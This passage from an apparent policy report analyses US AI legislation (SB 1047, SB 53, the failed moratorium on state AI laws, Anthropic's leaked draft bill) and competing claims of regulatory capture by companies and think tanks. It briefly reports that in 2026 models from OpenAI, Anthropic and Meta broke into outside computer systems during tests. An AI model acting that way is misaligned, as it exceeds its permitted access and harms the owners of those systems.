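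The groups that sponsored SB 1047 openly worked to pass it, so they should get the credit or blame for it. Think tanks argued about the bill, and some of its ideas, such as using computing power as a threshold, came from the same research community that advised the White House. The think tanks may therefore have been a source of the sponsors' ideas, but that does not make the bill theirs.

The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). After Wiener made some of the changes Anthropic had asked for, the company's chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

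Claims to have stopped SB 1047 can be checked against the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). In it, Newsom stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The Hill also quotes his worry that the bill would curtail innovation.

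These reasons do not point to one outside adviser. A company that opposed the bill because of its cost is unlikely to have asked for a law covering more models, although it could welcome the argument as grounds for a veto. Academic researchers and think tanks had also criticised size thresholds. The industry's lobbying, the governor's wish to keep AI companies in the state and his doubts about the bill's design could each have been enough to prompt the veto, and the message cannot show which was decisive.

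### The expert report

Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had asked several experts to help California develop better rules. Three of them led the resulting report: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. According to the Office of the Governor of California (2025), Newsom wanted an empirical analysis of the most capable models and their risks.

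By choosing the experts, Newsom also influenced the advice he was likely to get. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024 because she thought it would harm academic and open research. She also ran a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Cuéllar, by contrast, had long been interested in the risks of advanced AI, and he joined Anthropic's trust seven months after the report came out. If Newsom had wanted only a defence of his veto, he could have chosen a less varied group.

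*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists more than twenty contributors, mostly from Stanford and Berkeley, and names their institutions for identification only. Carnegie, a think tank, supplied one of the three leaders and one of the two lead writers, Scott Singer. It contributed as part of a panel that the governor had created, which gave it much more direct access to him than any institute has when it publishes on its own.

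The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft report in March 2025, collected comments and released the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group did not endorse or oppose any bill. Its report (2025) called its approach "trust but verify". MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) lists protection for whistleblowers and more openness by developers among the group's principles.

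### How far SB 53 follows the report

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first. Two of the first bill's sponsors, Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, also backed SB 53. The Secure AI Project, another advocacy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
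|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Write, follow and publish one | Make safety practices more transparent | Write, follow and publish one |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Set up a reporting system | Report to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protect them | Protect them | Protect them |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | Encourage assessment by third parties | No audits required |

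The text of SB 53 follows the report closely, except on outside checks. But most of what they share was already in SB 1047, so the report cannot be the original source. SB 53 also keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The main difference between the bills is that SB 53 doesn't require companies to be able to switch a model off and creates no new liability for the harm a model causes. A company that breaks SB 53's requirements can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

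The bill's changes during 2025 are more informative. When Wiener presented SB 53 early in the year, it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July, a few weeks after the panel's final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was acting on the panel's recommendations. The law's opening findings also mention the panel. The timing of the additions, their match with the panel's advice and Wiener's stated reason make up most of the evidence a researcher would look for in process tracing.

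Wiener had already put stricter versions of these duties in SB 1047, however, so the report probably did not change his mind about what was desirable. Wiener learned from it what Newsom might accept, and Newsom, who had commissioned it, gained a respectable reason to sign a bill similar to one he had rejected. In Kingdon's terms, the panel contributed more to the politics than to the stock of proposals.

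The labs also made the second bill, SB 53, easier to pass. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and by then most leading labs were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Companies resist a law less when it requires roughly what they already do than when it exposes them to lawsuits. The report probably made SB 53 more likely and shaped its emphasis on transparency, but Wiener and the sponsors would have tried again without it.

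SB 53 also partly addresses a criticism that Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, made in April 2025. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that thresholds based on a model's training would quickly go out of date because developers had begun to improve models through long additional training after the first stage. Many older thresholds would not have captured the resulting models. Ball preferred to regulate companies instead of individual models. SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts later training towards it, and it reserves the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. Ball's paper appeared early enough to have influenced the bill, but several other people made the same points that spring, and no public evidence shows that Wiener's office relied on his version.

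### The campaign to stop state AI laws

While California was preparing its report, Congress was debating whether to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, as Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* noted. Supporters feared that companies would face fifty different sets of rules. Opponents thought the ban would leave the public with no rules, because Congress had passed no general AI law to replace state laws.

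Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, had proposed something similar a year earlier in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium* (May 2024). He wanted Congress to pause new AI regulation while policymakers learned more about the technology. He cited earlier pauses, such as the limits Congress placed on taxing internet access in 1998 and on safety rules for private space travel in 2004.

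In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium into a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that regulated AI models or automated decision systems, except those that applied to all technologies alike or made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it.

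R Street's proposal clearly came early enough to have influenced the clause. Thierer also testified in favour of the moratorium before a House subcommittee on 21 May, but the full committee had approved the text a week earlier, so his testimony cannot explain how the clause got into it. He had worked on technology policy in Washington for decades, and congressional staff very probably knew his proposal.

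The details of the House clause partly support Thierer. Most earlier proposals to override state laws would have replaced them with a federal standard. The House adopted a less common form, a temporary pause with nothing in place of the state laws. But Thierer had also wanted Congress to hold back new federal AI agencies and licensing schemes, and the House clause restrained only the states.

Pressure from companies is the main rival explanation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to relieve AI developers of state rules, and large technology companies and investors made similar requests. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills that year, so the companies had an urgent reason to want a pause. Many Republicans also disliked AI regulation on principle. Congress would probably have considered some way of blocking state laws in 2025 even if R Street had never written about it.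 Thierer most likely contributed the form of the proposal, which had precedents and which legislators could describe as a chance to learn.

R Street takes money from companies as well as foundations, and its proposal suited the technology industry. In 2024 Cruz had questioned RAND about drafts, meetings and funders. The same standard would apply to R Street, but he did not ask those questions about its proposal. He had become chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee and was leading the effort to pass the moratorium in the Senate.

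### Defeat in the Senate and later attempts

Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him and then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Blackburn's stated reasons were to keep children safe online and to protect musicians from AI imitations, on which Tennessee had passed a law. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had also objected to losing their powers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year moratorium too blunt in the New York Times, so the leading labs disagreed. Think tanks also worked against the moratorium. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research centre, published polls in which most voters opposed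 it.

The size of the vote exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because many senators joined once the clause was certain to fail. This also makes it nearly impossible to credit any single group with the defeat. State officials' objections probably mattered most, since they came from the senators' own party and concerned laws already in force.

Supporters tried again within months. In late 2025, House leaders looked for a way to add a ban to the annual defence bill but lacked the votes. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funds. It also called for a proposal that Congress could pass. A June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald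 J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), still lists the order among the president's achievements, as protection from "varying State laws".

The campaign has also moved from think-tank papers to elections. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a CNBC report on Leading the Future, a political action committee whose contributors include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. A connected group, Build American AI, launched a $10 million campaign for a uniform national policy. A Wall Street Journal report in the same article describes some state laws as the work of non-profits tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has many members who worry about AI.

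Each side has portrayed the other's policies as the product of a small, well-funded network, but the history of the moratorium is more ordinary. A think tank had an idea ready, companies with a strong interest wanted something like it, and sympathetic legislators put it into a bill. It failed when elected officials organised against it. Eighteen months after the House vote, Congress had still not passed a general ban on state AI laws.

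### Congress in 2026

AI safety returned to the agenda in the summer of 2026 after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In mid-September ten House members from both parties wrote to House leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). Don Beyer, a Democrat, led the letter, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has worked on AI policy for years, signed it.

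They pointed to dozens of existing bipartisan bills on oversight, security and transparency. Their letter also criticized the labs' control of information. They wrote that OpenAI had not known for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, and that Congress could not depend on "self-selected public reporting".

The politics were less favourable. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" that same week, and the House was about to leave for a recess lasting until after the midterm elections. In July, the Congressional Research Service had described two very different approaches. One bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, dealt with transparency, assessment and security testing for the most capable models.

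### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft provided for outside evaluators but would not have required them to be licensed. The government would have had to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could stop a model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

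Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the leading bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Two of these terms differ from earlier think-tank proposals. Alstott told the Senate in 2023 that the government should be able to hold back a model until its developer had fixed the problems. The developer would then have had to show that the model was safe, whereas Anthropic's draft would have required the government to prove that it was dangerous. In 2025 Ball proposed that private bodies check the labs, with government authorising and overseeing those bodies and legal protection only for companies that signed up. SB 813, a similar California bill, stalled that year. Evaluators under Anthropic's draft would have had no such official approval, which might have made it easier for a lab to choose a lenient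 one.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for each choice. Few evaluators have the skills to test the newest models, and a licensing system could exclude some of those evaluators for years. Officials could also abuse a broad power to block models, and Anthropic had reason to take that danger seriously after its disputes with the Trump administration. But the company would have been subject to the rules, so readers were right to compare its text with the alternatives before accepting its reasons.

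### Do labs still need think tanks?

In 2023, as with the first chip controls, a few researchers at RAND, CSET and similar centres supplied much of the expertise. By 2026 the largest labs employed former White House officials, retained lobbyists and had supporters with money to spend on elections. Anthropic could draft a bill and send it to Congress without help.

Labs therefore need think tanks much less for drafting and for access, but the reaction to Anthropic's draft shows that they still lack the credibility of an independent source. People who might have welcomed the same clauses from a university treated them as the demands of a regulated company, and Anthropic's good reputation among safety advocates did not prevent the backlash. In California, by contrast, Newsom and Wiener could both accept a report by academics and a think-tank president, although it recommended less than the sponsors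 of SB 1047 had wanted and more than many companies had wanted.

A lab could try to borrow that trust by passing its ideas to a friendly institute. Legislators would then find it harder to recognise the company's interests than in the leaked bill, whose author was known. Confidential drafting makes this harder still, whether the author works at a lab or at a think tank, as Alstott did when he circulated his licensing plan.

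Legislators may need outside advice more than before, because the labs now have far more experts than they do. New organisations are forming to provide it. In July 2026 former officials from the Obama and Biden administrations announced the American Innovation Policy Forum, whose fellows planned to start briefing lawmakers that autumn, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative*. Its founder, Alex Roark, wants to define a Democratic position on AI before the 2028 presidential election. The forum will give one party more expertise, but legislators will need another source for a neutral comparison of Anthropic's bill with its rivals.

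## Regulatory capture: three arguments and the replies to them

Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules away from the public interest and towards a regulated or otherwise interested group. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, starts from a stricter academic definition, which requires that the steering be consistent or repeated and that the industry intended it and acted to bring it about.

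Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things: what the public interest required, that the rules moved away from it, and that the interested group deliberately caused at least part of the move. Influence, shared views and reliance on expertise can resemble capture without meeting this test. RAND influenced Biden's executive order on AI, but that was capture only if the order served RAND or its funders at the public's expense. An official and a think tank may both fear China's progress in AI without either having influenced the other. An official may also rely on a chip specialist because nobody in the department understands chips, and the specialist's advice may well improve the rule.

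The public interest is the hardest part to establish. Harvard government professor Daniel Carpenter suggested on ProMarket, a website about business and politics, that researchers use the intent of statutes as a benchmark. An agency that departs from a law to suit the industry would then be at least partly captured. This works poorly for AI safety because Congress has passed no general AI law for an agency to depart from.

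Capture can lead to too much regulation or too little. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Later scholars added cases in which companies weaken or block rules. Accusations of both kinds are common in AI policy, so people who complain of "capture" may want opposite remedies.

AI companies are also not the only groups that might capture an AI regulator, so a rule they oppose doesn't necessarily serve the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, health-care providers and media companies, who could also try to influence the regulator for their own benefit.

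Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces the benefits of regulation, while strong capture makes regulation harmful. Carpenter thinks capture alone rarely justifies scrapping a whole system of rules.

### Information capture and cultural capture

Groups can capture a regulator without paying anyone. Agencies have a duty to consider every submission, and well-resourced groups exploit this by sending in so much complex material that officials cannot assess it properly. The law professor Wendy Wagner called this tactic "information capture".

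Public comments on AI show little sign of this. Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited fewer sources in their comments than universities or civil society groups did, though they concluded only that comments alone did not seem to be a means of information capture. AI companies probably gain more by withholding information than by supplying too much of it, because nobody outside a lab can check a claim about an unreleased model unless the lab allows it.

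Cultural capture is subtler. Kwak, a law professor, developed the idea to explain why American regulators relaxed so many rules for banks before the financial crisis of 2007–2008. He thought bankers had persuaded regulators that deregulation was good for the public, but only partly through argument and evidence. According to ProMarket, he identified three other influences: regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially.

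One of his examples is from 2003, when the federal regulator of national banks proposed to override more state banking laws. It received more than 2,700 comments, and most that were not form letters opposed the plan. The regulator changed some details but kept the core of the proposal.

The theory of cultural capture fits AI policy well. Officials, think-tank researchers and lab staff are often former colleagues, and the heads of AI companies have great prestige. But people who share a career path may also agree because they have read the same evidence. Kwak himself wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013) that it was hard to tell cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, which makes it hard to prove that any one of them mattered.

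### Why a match is not proof

Many accusations of capture rest on the fact that a company wanted a rule and the government adopted it. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2013) criticise generations of research for relying on this kind of evidence. The company's interest may coincide with the public's, or elected officials may be representing an industry that matters to their voters. An agency may also have good reasons to give some companies' circumstances more weight.

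Anthropic, for example, supports strict limits on selling AI chips to China, and the Biden administration imposed them. Many members of Congress with no connection to Anthropic wanted the same limits, and some thought the administration was too lenient. The agreement between Anthropic's position and the administration's policy would be evidence of capture only if Anthropic had pushed the government into controls that harmed the public.

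Critics should also judge a rule by what officials could have known when they made it. As Kwak notes, a bad outcome does not prove that a policy was bad, because a reasonable policy can fail through bad luck.

### What experts and news articles can show

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 for their paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting. For example, companies told officials that regulation would let China win an AI race, or steered discussion towards technical details that only engineers could follow.

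| Channel of company influence | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

Experts in three interviews thought that think tanks could come under the same kinds of influence as universities. But most of those interviewed did not believe that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried mainly that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Experts in only three interviews discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

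Interviews can reveal channels that leave no public record and produce examples that other researchers can check, but they cannot show how often a channel works or whether it changed a rule. Wei and colleagues chose their experts partly through their own contacts, and the list they showed interviewees may have prompted some answers. Eight of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, who know the subject well but have an interest in how others see it. No one from a company that develops general-purpose AI took part.

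Kevin Wei, the lead author, was a fellow at RAND, and gifts from RAND's supporters funded the study through RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, whose donors include Open Philanthropy. The study covers only companies' influence, although the authors acknowledge that other special interests can affect policy too. That limit is reasonable for one study, but it excludes donors such as RAND's own, so the results cannot help settle whether those donors have too much influence.

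*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, ranging from bribery and lobbying to sponsoring events and "hyping technologies". The researchers developed the list from earlier research, news stories and ten months of weekly meetings among seven experts. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Of these, 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

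Two people labelled each article separately. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on, which left 249 instances. The most common types were trying to shape public debate and breaking or stretching existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour.

The list is useful for anyone investigating a particular rule. The count is much less informative, because it depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the shared collection but only 3 percent of those from Reuters. The count can also include cases where no rule was captured, such as when a company lobbies and loses or complains in public about unfair treatment.

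Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or how these mechanisms affect rules. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers also said that they could not draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. The study's conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency therefore goes well beyond its data.

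### Who gained from the rules

Neither study compares accusations of capture with the rules that governments adopted or rejected. For the main American rules and proposals, the public record at least shows who would have borne the cost and what position some of the companies took.

| Rule or proposal | Who bears most of the cost | Where companies stood |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, from 2022 | Chip makers and Chinese AI developers | Nvidia fought tighter controls; Anthropic supported strict ones |
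| Reporting rules in Biden's order, 2023 | Developers of the largest new models | Seven companies had already promised similar measures |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave it qualified support after changes |
| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Mainly AI developers with revenue above $500 million | Anthropic endorsed it |
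| Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, rejected in 2025 | People whom the state laws protect | OpenAI had asked for relief from state rules; Anthropic's chief executive opposed a ten-year ban |

The companies disagreed about most of these measures, so a critic who alleges capture by "the AI industry" has to say which companies were responsible and what they gained that the others did not.

### Argument one: company money weakens regulation

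Consumer groups and many academics argue that technology companies pay think tanks to keep regulation weak. Their argument has four premises: companies fund think tanks that advise on AI, the money changes the advice, the changed advice weakens regulation, and the public suffers as a result.

The funding is beyond dispute, since the think tanks publish much of it themselves, but it is much less clear whether the money changes their advice. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can back academics who already share their views instead of paying others to change theirs. Companies can choose free-market institutes in the same way.

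Think tanks reply that donors do not control their work. CNAS makes this a written condition of every gift, and it has argued for tighter chip controls while taking money from Nvidia. This is a good answer to the charge that donors pay for particular conclusions, but it does not address the charge that donors decide which institutes have enough money to be heard.

The premise that the advice weakens rules has less support. The best American example is R Street, which takes company money. Its proposal for a pause in AI regulation probably shaped the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025. But companies were asking the government directly for much the same thing, and the Senate removed the ban.

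Critics can answer that a think tank mainly helps a company by making the company's requests look respectable, which would leave little evidence. They may be right, but the claim would then be very hard to test, and a company with dozens of lobbyists and access to the president doesn't obviously need the help.

A weaker rule is not always worse. Wei's interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, including innovation, legal certainty, preventing harm and protecting rights. Supporters of the ban on state laws thought that fifty sets of rules would slow a useful technology. Anyone who treats every light rule as a result of capture is assuming that these supporters were wrong.

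AI companies do gain from the lack of a general federal law, because they avoid duties and legal liability, but they would gain just as much if Congress had failed to act because its members disagreed. To test the argument, a researcher could compare what an institute published before its first company grant, while it received company money, and after the money stopped. If its conclusions, choice of subjects and number of staff stayed much the same, company money probably made little difference. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for AI policy.

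Some of these critics have funders with a background in technology as well. The AI Accountability Lab, where Birhane works, receives grants from Luminate and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative, both connected with Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. It also receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, the European AI & Society Fund and the Bestseller Foundation. These grants give the lab no obvious stake in an AI company, but foundations, like companies, choose whom to support.

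### Argument two: Anthropic's allies promote alarm

Two articles from September 2026 reverse the accusation. Crozier (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. Four days later, the Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a self-reinforcing system of AI companies, wealthy donors, safety researchers and subsidised journalists.

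In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. People with a stake in Anthropic, or close to it, pay for organisations that warn about AI.
2. These organisations exaggerate the danger because of those ties.
3. The resulting fear leads to new rules and gives outside evaluators more power.
4. The rules protect established labs such as Anthropic from competitors.

The claim about money is largely true, since the main donors behind Coefficient Giving were early investors in Anthropic. The Foundation for Freedom Online also stresses that RAND gets more than half its money from the federal government. It cites this as evidence of a cosy relationship with the state, but the federal funding makes control by Anthropic's investors less likely.

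The accusation of exaggeration needs evidence beyond financial interest, because a person who gains financially from a warning may still be right. The foundation complains that safety organisations "produce and interpret alarming incidents". But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta themselves disclosed the most alarming incidents of 2026, in which their models broke into other organisations' computers. And if METR, which the foundation calls Anthropic's favoured evaluator, were trying to spread fear, it would probably not have agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

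Coefficient denies that it works for Anthropic's interests, and its main donors were funding research on AI's dangers before Anthropic existed. But the shares could still have affected them since.

Much of the foundation's case is about individuals. It sees people who once policed online speech moving into control of AI. In 2021 Aviv Ovadya, who works on technology and democracy, suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's reach without banning him, such as delaying his posts by seven days. In 2023 he joined a committee advising OpenAI on ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. Ovadya did make such a move, but he was advising Anthropic's chief competitor, so his career is poor evidence of a network that serves Anthropic.

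The foundation's point about evaluators is stronger. If outsiders help decide which models are safe to release, the public has reason to ask who chose them and who they answer to. Critics who want much stricter control of the labs ask the same questions. So far, though, the labs have invited the embedded evaluators in and can send them away, so any power the evaluators have depends on the labs.

The argument's best example on rules is the drafting work for Biden's executive order on AI by RAND, which Open Philanthropy funded. But the government left out the strictest measures that RAND's Jeff Alstott had proposed, and Trump later revoked the order.

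The claim that such rules protect established labs comes from Stigler's theory. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the theory to AI, arguing that the best-organised companies will shape any rules written specially for a new technology. He would rather let courts apply existing law on matters such as fraud and injury, which would still leave labs liable for harm. Dickinson, a law professor, thanks participants in a fellows' meeting of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of new technology regulation.

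His theory holds for rules that cost every company about the same, because large companies can absorb the expense more easily. But AI safety rules mostly exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for large developers, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models. An economist at a US think tank told Wei that worries about regulatory barriers made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which would be odd if the bill had protected it from competitors.

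Established labs could still benefit in other ways. The former staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors have to spend as much. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, since most leading labs were already publishing safety plans when Anthropic endorsed it. But the chip controls probably helped American labs more than any other measure in the table, because they held back Chinese competitors. Anthropic supported strict controls, but so did many politicians and researchers, for national security reasons.

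In October 2026, many safety advocates attacked Anthropic's own draft bill as too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it. If safety groups worked for the company, they should have welcomed the draft, so the criticism is some evidence against that theory. The strength of that evidence depends on how many of the critics receive money from Coefficient or from people at Anthropic.

A series of campaigns by Coefficient's grantees for rules that burden Anthropic more than its competitors would clearly refute the claim of capture. An email in which a donor asked a grantee to spare Anthropic would be powerful evidence for the claim, as would a grantee dropping a demand after the company objected. No document showing either has become public.

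The accusers also have backers. The conservative billionaire Philip Anschutz launched the Washington Examiner. Mike Benz, who was a State Department official in Trump's first administration, founded Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it regards as censorship. The foundation's donation page is in the name of the Institute for Citizen Focused Service, which discloses little about its large donors.

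Companies that dislike regulation also find the accusation of capture useful. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture, including statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A post on the forum LessWrong calls the tactic *reverse regulatory capture*. Nvidia used a similar tactic in 2025 when it portrayed chip bills written by Republicans as the work of "AI doomers".

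### Argument three: extreme risks crowd out present harms

A third group of critics thinks that officials spend too much time on the risk of an AI catastrophe. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper about AI's effects on people's skills and its potential to be addictive, argues that a few companies have great power over how the public understands AI safety, while think tanks, other non-profits and academics also press their concerns on policymakers. Harms that interest these groups less then tend to be overlooked.

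The full argument also includes the claim that officials have limited time, so the hours they spend on extreme risks are unavailable for discrimination, privacy or fraud. This supposedly benefits labs, because rules on present harms would cost them money now, whereas rules on extreme risks mostly concern models they have yet to build.

Donors have put a lot of money into work on extreme risks. There is also some evidence that labs can benefit from how others frame the problem. An AI ethics researcher told Wei that the focus on systems that generate text and images draws attention away from police, military and surveillance uses. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge, who found that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI companies.

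The evidence that attention to extreme risks crowds out present harms is weaker. Biden's order covered civil rights and consumer protection as well as dangerous models. Federal documents from 2016 to 2020 contained few concrete proposals on inequality, before extreme risks had become a major subject in Washington. Concern about present harms also helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn withdrew her support to protect children and musicians.

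Local politics is even harder to reconcile with the argument. By May 2026 at least 54 American towns and counties had passed moratoriums on new data centres, according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze on large data centres, but the governor vetoed it. Present concerns about electricity bills and water use have produced far more local restrictions than fear of a catastrophe has.

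Crowding out is more plausible within a single office or think tank. A senator with one AI adviser has to choose what that person works on, and a think tank with one large donor will probably study what the donor cares about. Horizon, whose fellows have filled such advisory posts, denies selecting them for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Even so, an adviser who is most worried about biological weapons may have little time left to work on privacy issues.

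The labs' behaviour only partly supports the argument. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the most ambitious American bill on extreme risks, which would have exposed it to lawsuits. Talk of catastrophe led to that bill, which is evidence against the claim that such talk mainly protects labs from regulation. A lab might still want attention to extreme risks without binding laws, and the voluntary promises of 2023 would suit it. But the largest threat to state laws on present harms was the ban on state AI laws proposed in 2025. Companies and free-market institutes pressed for that kind of relief, while Anthropic's chief executive, who often warns of extreme risks, opposed the ten-year version.

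It is also doubtful that this would count as capture. *Brainrot* uses a broad definition that includes capture by special interest groups outside the industry. Under the stricter definition, a donor who sincerely fears a catastrophe and persuades officials to prepare for it has set the agenda, perhaps badly, but has not captured them for the industry. Whether the public loses depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which cannot be determined from a theory of capture.

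Researchers could test for crowding out by counting hearings, bills, enforcement cases and research grants on present harms before and after extreme risks became prominent. If work on both kinds of harm grew together, that would be strong evidence against the argument. A fall in work on present harms would support it, especially if officials' records showed that they had dropped a privacy bill to make time for one on catastrophic risk.

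Groups that emphasise present harms have faced questions about their own funding. The Bitcoin Policy Institute blames foreign influence for much of the opposition to data centres. One of its main examples is the $1,255,000 that the foundation of Hansjörg Wyss, a Swiss billionaire, gave in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter calling for a national moratorium on data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a moratorium 107 days later, and the institute takes the short gap as a sign of coordination.

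A grant to a group that works on financial regulation, followed by one signature among hundreds, is weak evidence that the donor wanted or caused the bill. The institute acknowledges that Americans have legitimate concerns about energy and water. It also has an interest in the outcome because it promotes Bitcoin, an industry whose data centres use a lot of power.

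## Independence: what it requires and which safeguards protect it

A think tank is independent if it can choose its questions, reach its findings and publish them without the consent of a funder or partner. It may have some of these freedoms but not others. Outsiders can often see who funds a think tank and what it concludes, but not whether the funder influenced the conclusions. That makes accusations of capture hard to settle, and it is one reason think tanks adopt rules to protect their independence.

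In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a report on drone exports. Michèle Flournoy, then its chief executive, sent a proposal to the ambassador of the United Arab Emirates and asked "whether this is what you had in mind", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*. The ambassador later praised the finished study. CNAS then released a public report suggesting that American reluctance to supply drones drove countries to China, with the Emirates as one example. The researchers may have reached every finding honestly, but a foreign government had commented on the plan for the study, and a think tank's promise to keep control of its text does not cover comments made at that stage.

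An organization can reach its own conclusions without being free to publish all of its work. METR drew its own conclusions about Anthropic's research in 2026, but the company removed much of the evidence. RAND's government clients can keep its results classified.

Being independent is different from appearing independent. A researcher who softens a sentence to please a donor has lost some independence even if nobody finds out, while one who ignores the donor completely may still look compromised. Appearance matters because officials have to decide how far to trust work they have no time to check. But most of the common safeguards disclose a conflict of interest without removing it.

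### Donor lists and the Quincy tracker

A donor list lets readers compare a think tank's conclusions with its funders' interests. Think tanks have no legal duty to publish one, as the watchdog POGO points out in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, so each decides what to reveal.

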